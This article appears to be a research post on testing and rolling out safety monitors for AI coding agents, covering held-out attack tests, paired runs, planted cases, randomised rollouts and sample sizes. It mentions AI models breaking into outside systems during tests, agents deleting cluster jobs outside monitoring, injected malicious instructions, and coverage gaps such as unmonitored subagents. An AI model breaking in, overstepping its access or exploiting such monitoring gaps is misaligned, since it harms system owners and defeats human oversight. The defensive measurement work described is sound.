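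When a team fixes the misses it finds in a monitor, the monitor will score better on those cases even if the fix works on nothing else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode against them. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught, so its compatibility on harmful cases was about 98%.

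### Running the same tasks with each monitor

Next, the team lets each monitor interrupt the agent on the same tasks, from the same starting point, in an isolated copy of the system. Pairing the runs keeps differences in task difficulty from affecting the comparison. If D is the share of tasks that end differently in the two runs and δ is the difference in success rates, the team needs about 7.85 × D/δ² tasks to detect that difference. The factor 7.85 is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)², for a 5% significance level and 80% power.

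For one of the agents that Vasudev and colleagues tested, about 22% of HotPotQA tasks would change outcome if the same run were repeated. At that rate, a test would need about 1,900 tasks, each run with both monitors, to detect a three-percentage-point drop in the success rate. If each monitor were tested on different tasks, the test would need about 4,300 per monitor. A pilot of 50 tasks can detect only a very large drop.

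The test should use tasks that the agent can complete without the added hazards. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan added hazards only to tasks that their agent could already complete, so a failure was less likely to reflect a lack of ability.

Testers learn more from adding new tasks than from repeating the same ones. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs built 72 scenarios with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent would read, and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But attempts at the same scenario tend to end the same way. Based on the 72 scenarios instead, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar scenarios that would work is about 4%.

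This test also gives little evidence of how much auto mode helped, because even without it the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in only 0.09% of attempts.

### Watching live traffic without acting on it

A shadow run can expose traffic that the monitor never receives. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, reports that Anthropic's monitors read 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents in its internal traffic, but only 0.2% of other internal tool-using traffic that arrived through the company's programming interface. According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If an agent took 100 harmful actions there and the system sampled each one independently, the chance of reading at least one would be 18%.

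A monitor's own logs don't include the actions it never received. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week inspection at Anthropic by a researcher from METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic's monitoring turned out not to cover agents outside Claude Code, and it missed calls made by subagents, which are agents started by another agent. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic was unmonitored, but its monitors of written reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests during which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A team should therefore compare the number of actions its monitor received with a count from another source, such as the logs of the tools the agent used.

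The first flag in each shadow run is a sound basis for comparison, but the total number of flags may be too high or too low. The agent carries on after an action that the new monitor would have blocked, so later flags come from a sequence of actions that the block would have changed. The run also leaves out what the agent would have tried after being blocked. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that after a refusal, OpenAI's coding agent found an acceptable way to continue in more than half of cases.

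### Planting cases to test the reviewers

A monitor's flag prevents harm only if someone acts on it. A team can measure every step up to the reviewer's decision by planting invented harmful cases in the normal flow. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of them, later filters pass on 60% of those, and reviewers recognise 70% of the remaining cases as harmful. Then only about 38% of the planted cases lead to action. Raising the monitor's catch rate to 95% would bring the total to about 40%, while raising the filters' share to 80% would bring it to about 50%.

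The filters matter a great deal at the scale developers work at. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. If the filters chose at random, a flagged attack would have a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. They presumably do much better, but we can't tell how much better from the monitor's catch rate. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not what share of those attacks reaches a reviewer. It recommends publishing that share, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection.

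Anthropic used planted cases to compare auto mode with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the request changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode judged the same commands:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

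The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop supports the idea of approval fatigue, although testers who saw many requests may have differed from the rest in other ways. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The experiment also didn't compare false alarms.

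If reviewers read 50 cases a week, five planted cases would take up a tenth of their time and provide 65 results in a quarter, enough to measure a 70% recognition rate to within about 11 points. Planting more would give a quicker answer, but reviewers might look harder once they expected a test. The team also has to remove planted cases from its incident counts and training data. Obvious fakes will make both the monitor and the reviewers look better than they are.

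### A randomised rollout and its sample size

In the rollout, the team randomly chooses who gets the new monitor and keeps everyone else on the old one, so no control group is left unprotected. This comparison shows whether to switch monitors, but not whether monitoring is worthwhile at all. A team that has no monitor yet can introduce one to different groups in random order, so everyone eventually gets it and nobody loses existing protection while waiting.

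To detect a fall in the harm rate from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. For a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, that is about 471,000 runs per group, close to the 480,000 that the simpler rule for A/B tests gave. The team would expect 47 harms with the old monitor and 24 with the new one. Halving any other small rate would take about the same number of harms, which means roughly 47/p₁ runs per group.

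Showing that a monitor is no worse can take even more runs. If both monitors have a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, ruling out a 50% increase takes about 628,000 runs per group.

The gravest harms are too rare for any rollout to measure a monitor's effect on them. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a second scan of those found the four incidents already known. This gives only a rough rate, because the transcripts were not a random sample of use and one incident can involve several transcripts. But if the rate is anywhere near four in 481 million, detecting a halving of it would take billions of transcripts in each group.

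Konishi and colleagues describe a statistical method called CUPED, which reduces the number of users a trial needs by adjusting each user's result for their behaviour before the trial. If the results and the earlier behaviour have a correlation of 0.5, the trial needs a quarter fewer users. This can help with measures such as completed tasks, but it does little for rare harms, because almost no users have any in their earlier records.

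### Runs, users or teams

Randomising individual actions would give the most data, but a block changes what the agent does next. If chance picked a monitor for every action, most runs would mix the two, and the result would describe a system that nobody plans to deploy. The smallest sensible unit is therefore a whole run, and larger units capture more of the monitor's effects:

| Unit | What it adds | What it still mixes |
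|---|---|---|
| Run | The agent's reaction to repeated verdicts | Each user works with both monitors |
| User | Changes in how a person instructs and trusts the agent | The same reviewers read both monitors' flags |
| Team with its own reviewers | Review workload and reviewers' habits | Teams may share tools, advice and workarounds |

Larger units need more runs because runs by the same user or team resemble one another. The number of runs grows by a factor of

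1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of runs per unit and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike those runs are. With 50 runs per user and an ICC of 0.02, the factor is about 2, so each group needs about 930,000 runs. An ICC of 0.02 sounds small. But with harms this rare, it means that if one of a user's runs is harmful, each of the others has about a 2% chance of being harmful, 200 times the average. With 2,000 runs per team and an ICC of 0.005, each group needs about 5.2 million runs from about 2,600 teams.

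Few companies have that many teams. A company with a single group of reviewers can switch between monitors week by week, in random order, and compare the results. It should exclude data from the first day or two after each switch, while reviewers adjust. A few months would be enough to show whether the new monitor overloads the reviewers, but not whether it reduces rare harms.

### Randomising only where the monitors disagree

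To compare two monitors, a team can run both on every action and follow their shared verdict until they first disagree. The team then picks one monitor at random to control the rest of that run. Which monitor is in charge makes no difference while their verdicts match, so the runs assigned to each monitor are treated the same way until the random choice.

Suppose the monitors disagree at some point in 10,000 of every million runs, and harms would be distributed as follows:

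| Harms per million runs | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| In runs where the monitors always agree | 40 | 40 |
| In runs where they disagree | 60 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Among runs with a disagreement, the harm rate is 0.6% with the old monitor and 0.1% with the new one. Detecting that difference takes about 2,200 such runs per group, or 4,400 in total, which would arise in about 440,000 runs of ordinary traffic. The full comparison needs 942,000 runs across both groups, so using only runs with a disagreement roughly halves the traffic needed. It reduces the labour far more, because the team investigates 4,400 runs for harm instead of 942,000. The formula is rough when only about 15 harms are expected in the whole experiment, so a careful team would plan for a larger sample.

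This method has drawbacks. The agent has to wait for the slower monitor before each action. If the monitors send different explanations with a block, the agent may react differently even when both block the same action, so the team has to count those cases as disagreements too. Reviewers receive a mixture of both monitors' flags, so the team can't see how much work either monitor would create alone. The experiment also won't show whether data leaks move from emails to uploads if that happens only once the new monitor blocks most emails.

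It also means allowing some actions that one of the monitors would have blocked. If an action could do serious and irreversible damage, the team can block it whenever either monitor flags it and leave that run out of the experiment, but then the result doesn't apply to the actions that matter most.

### Substitute outcomes

A trial can be shorter if it measures a more common event instead of the harm itself. This could be a milder harm of the same kind, a dangerous action that another safeguard stopped just in time, or a change that users had to undo. If the event occurs in one run in 500 and the new monitor halves that rate, each group needs about 24,000 runs. If the monitor reduces the rate by only a fifth, each group needs about 176,000, so measuring a common event saves much less time when the monitor has a small effect on it.

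The best way to check a substitute measure is to see whether monitors that improved it also reduced the harm in earlier trials that measured both. A correlation between the two across individual runs isn't enough, as Booking.com found when a model raised clicks but made bookings less likely.

Few teams will have such a record, but they can at least reject substitute measures that a monitor can change without affecting the harm, such as the number of alerts that reviewers confirm. The same people should grade both groups without knowing which monitor was used. The team should also keep counting the real harm after the trial, because it may take months to discover that a substitute measure was misleading.

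### When to revert

A rollout can start with 1% of the work and grow to 5%, 25% and 50%, each time with a comparison group of the same size on the old monitor. Even 1% is enough for the team to notice a sharp rise in flags or a sharp drop in completed tasks. Claude Code similarly limits the damage from a monitor that blocks too much. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, within a session, auto mode hands decisions back to the user.

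Rare harms take longer to show up, so the team needs a rule for acting on a few of them. With groups of equal size and equally good monitors, each harm is as likely to fall in one group as in the other. Suppose the team will revert if eight or more of the first ten harms occur under the new monitor:

| Harm rate with the new monitor | Chance that the rule triggers |
|---|---|
| Same as with the old one | 5% |
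| Twice as high | 30% |
| Three times as high | 53% |

A company with a million runs a month and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would reach ten harms after about a month at the 5% stage. The rule would catch only about half of the monitors that triple the harm rate, so passing it is weak evidence of safety. A stricter rule, such as seven out of ten, would catch more bad monitors but would reject a good one 17% of the time. The team should choose the rule before the rollout begins. If it checks the results every day and reverts whenever they look bad, it will eventually revert almost any monitor by chance.

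### Checks after the rollout

A monitor that passed every test can still stop working. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a fault that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 133 million exchanges from the contractors who supply human feedback ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

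A disabled monitor and perfectly safe traffic look the same on a dashboard, because neither produces flags. Sending a planted request through every route each day would tell them apart within a day. This test would not have helped in another incident from the same report, in which agents outside the monitoring system deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Only an independent list of running agents would have revealed beforehand that some were not monitored.

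The team also needs random audits to estimate the harms that get through. It should repeat the replay and paired runs whenever the agent or the monitor changes. Searching old transcripts again can help too. Anthropic found its fourth break-in, which dated from January, only after realising that its first search had left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

### What developers publish

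Developers' published evidence covers parts of this plan. It is strongest on classifier accuracy, and includes some results from live use:

| System | Accuracy | Results in use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auto mode | Misses and false alarms on recorded, planted and synthetic cases | Serious harm among flagged sessions, code changes submitted per user |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Approval rate on real requests, catch rates on synthetic cases | Stops for human approval, recovery after a refusal |
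| OpenAI's code reviewer | Human grading of its comments, catch rate on known bugs | Share of comments that lead to a code change |
| Offline monitoring of internal agents | Share of synthetic attacks flagged (Anthropic), agreement with employees' reports (OpenAI) | Numbers of cases that monitors flag and people review |

None of these publications reports a randomised live comparison of two monitors. GovAI knew of no company besides Anthropic and OpenAI that had published information about its offline monitoring. Google's work on probes for Gemini (Kramár et al.) mainly reports error rates on sets of prompts.

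The clearest figures on interruptions are for Auto-review, which replaces the user's approval when OpenAI's coding agent tries to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it can work freely. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 needed approval. Auto-review allowed 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. On synthetic cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions. These figures show that Auto-review saves users a lot of time, but they don't show whether users suffered more or less harm.

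Anthropic comes closer to measuring harm. A model checked sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did. The percentages also depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode. In an invented example, each mode has a million sessions, of which 63 do serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally harmful. Reporting harmful sessions per million total sessions in each mode would avoid this problem.

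The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, because heavy users may be more likely to adopt the mode.

Trębacz and colleagues found that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the code reviewer's comments. This rate is a useful substitute outcome because it depends on what people did with the advice, but a reviewer could raise it by commenting only on errors that are easy to fix. The team also saw, but gave no figures for, fewer bug fixes after code was merged, which is a measure nearer to the real goal.

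### Are such trials too slow or too risky?

Developers release new agents every few months, so a trial that takes a year may compare two monitors for an agent that has already been replaced. A large developer has enough traffic for a big trial. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags amount to one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A trial of 942,000 runs would use a small part of that. Finding out which runs did harm takes longer than collecting them, and randomising only where the monitors disagree reduces that work.

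A company with 10,000 runs a month would need almost eight years, so it has to rely on paired runs, planted cases and whatever its supplier publishes. It can still measure review workload and large changes in completed tasks, where failures are most likely to depend on its own staff and systems.

If a new monitor is worse, a trial exposes fewer people to it than a full switch would. Suppose a company has a million runs a month and 100 harms. If the new monitor doubles the harm rate, a full switch adds 100 harms in the first month, while a trial on 5% of runs adds five. If it halves the rate, a full switch prevents 50 harms and the trial prevents only two or three. Counting that month alone, the trial is the better choice if there is more than a one in three chance that the new monitor doubles the harm rate rather than halving it. The trial's results also help in later months, so it is worthwhile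 even if that chance is somewhat lower.

Waiting is hardest to justify when the old monitor has a known hole that someone could exploit now. In that case, the team can add the new monitor to the old one immediately and run a randomised trial afterwards to measure how much useful work the extra blocks prevent.
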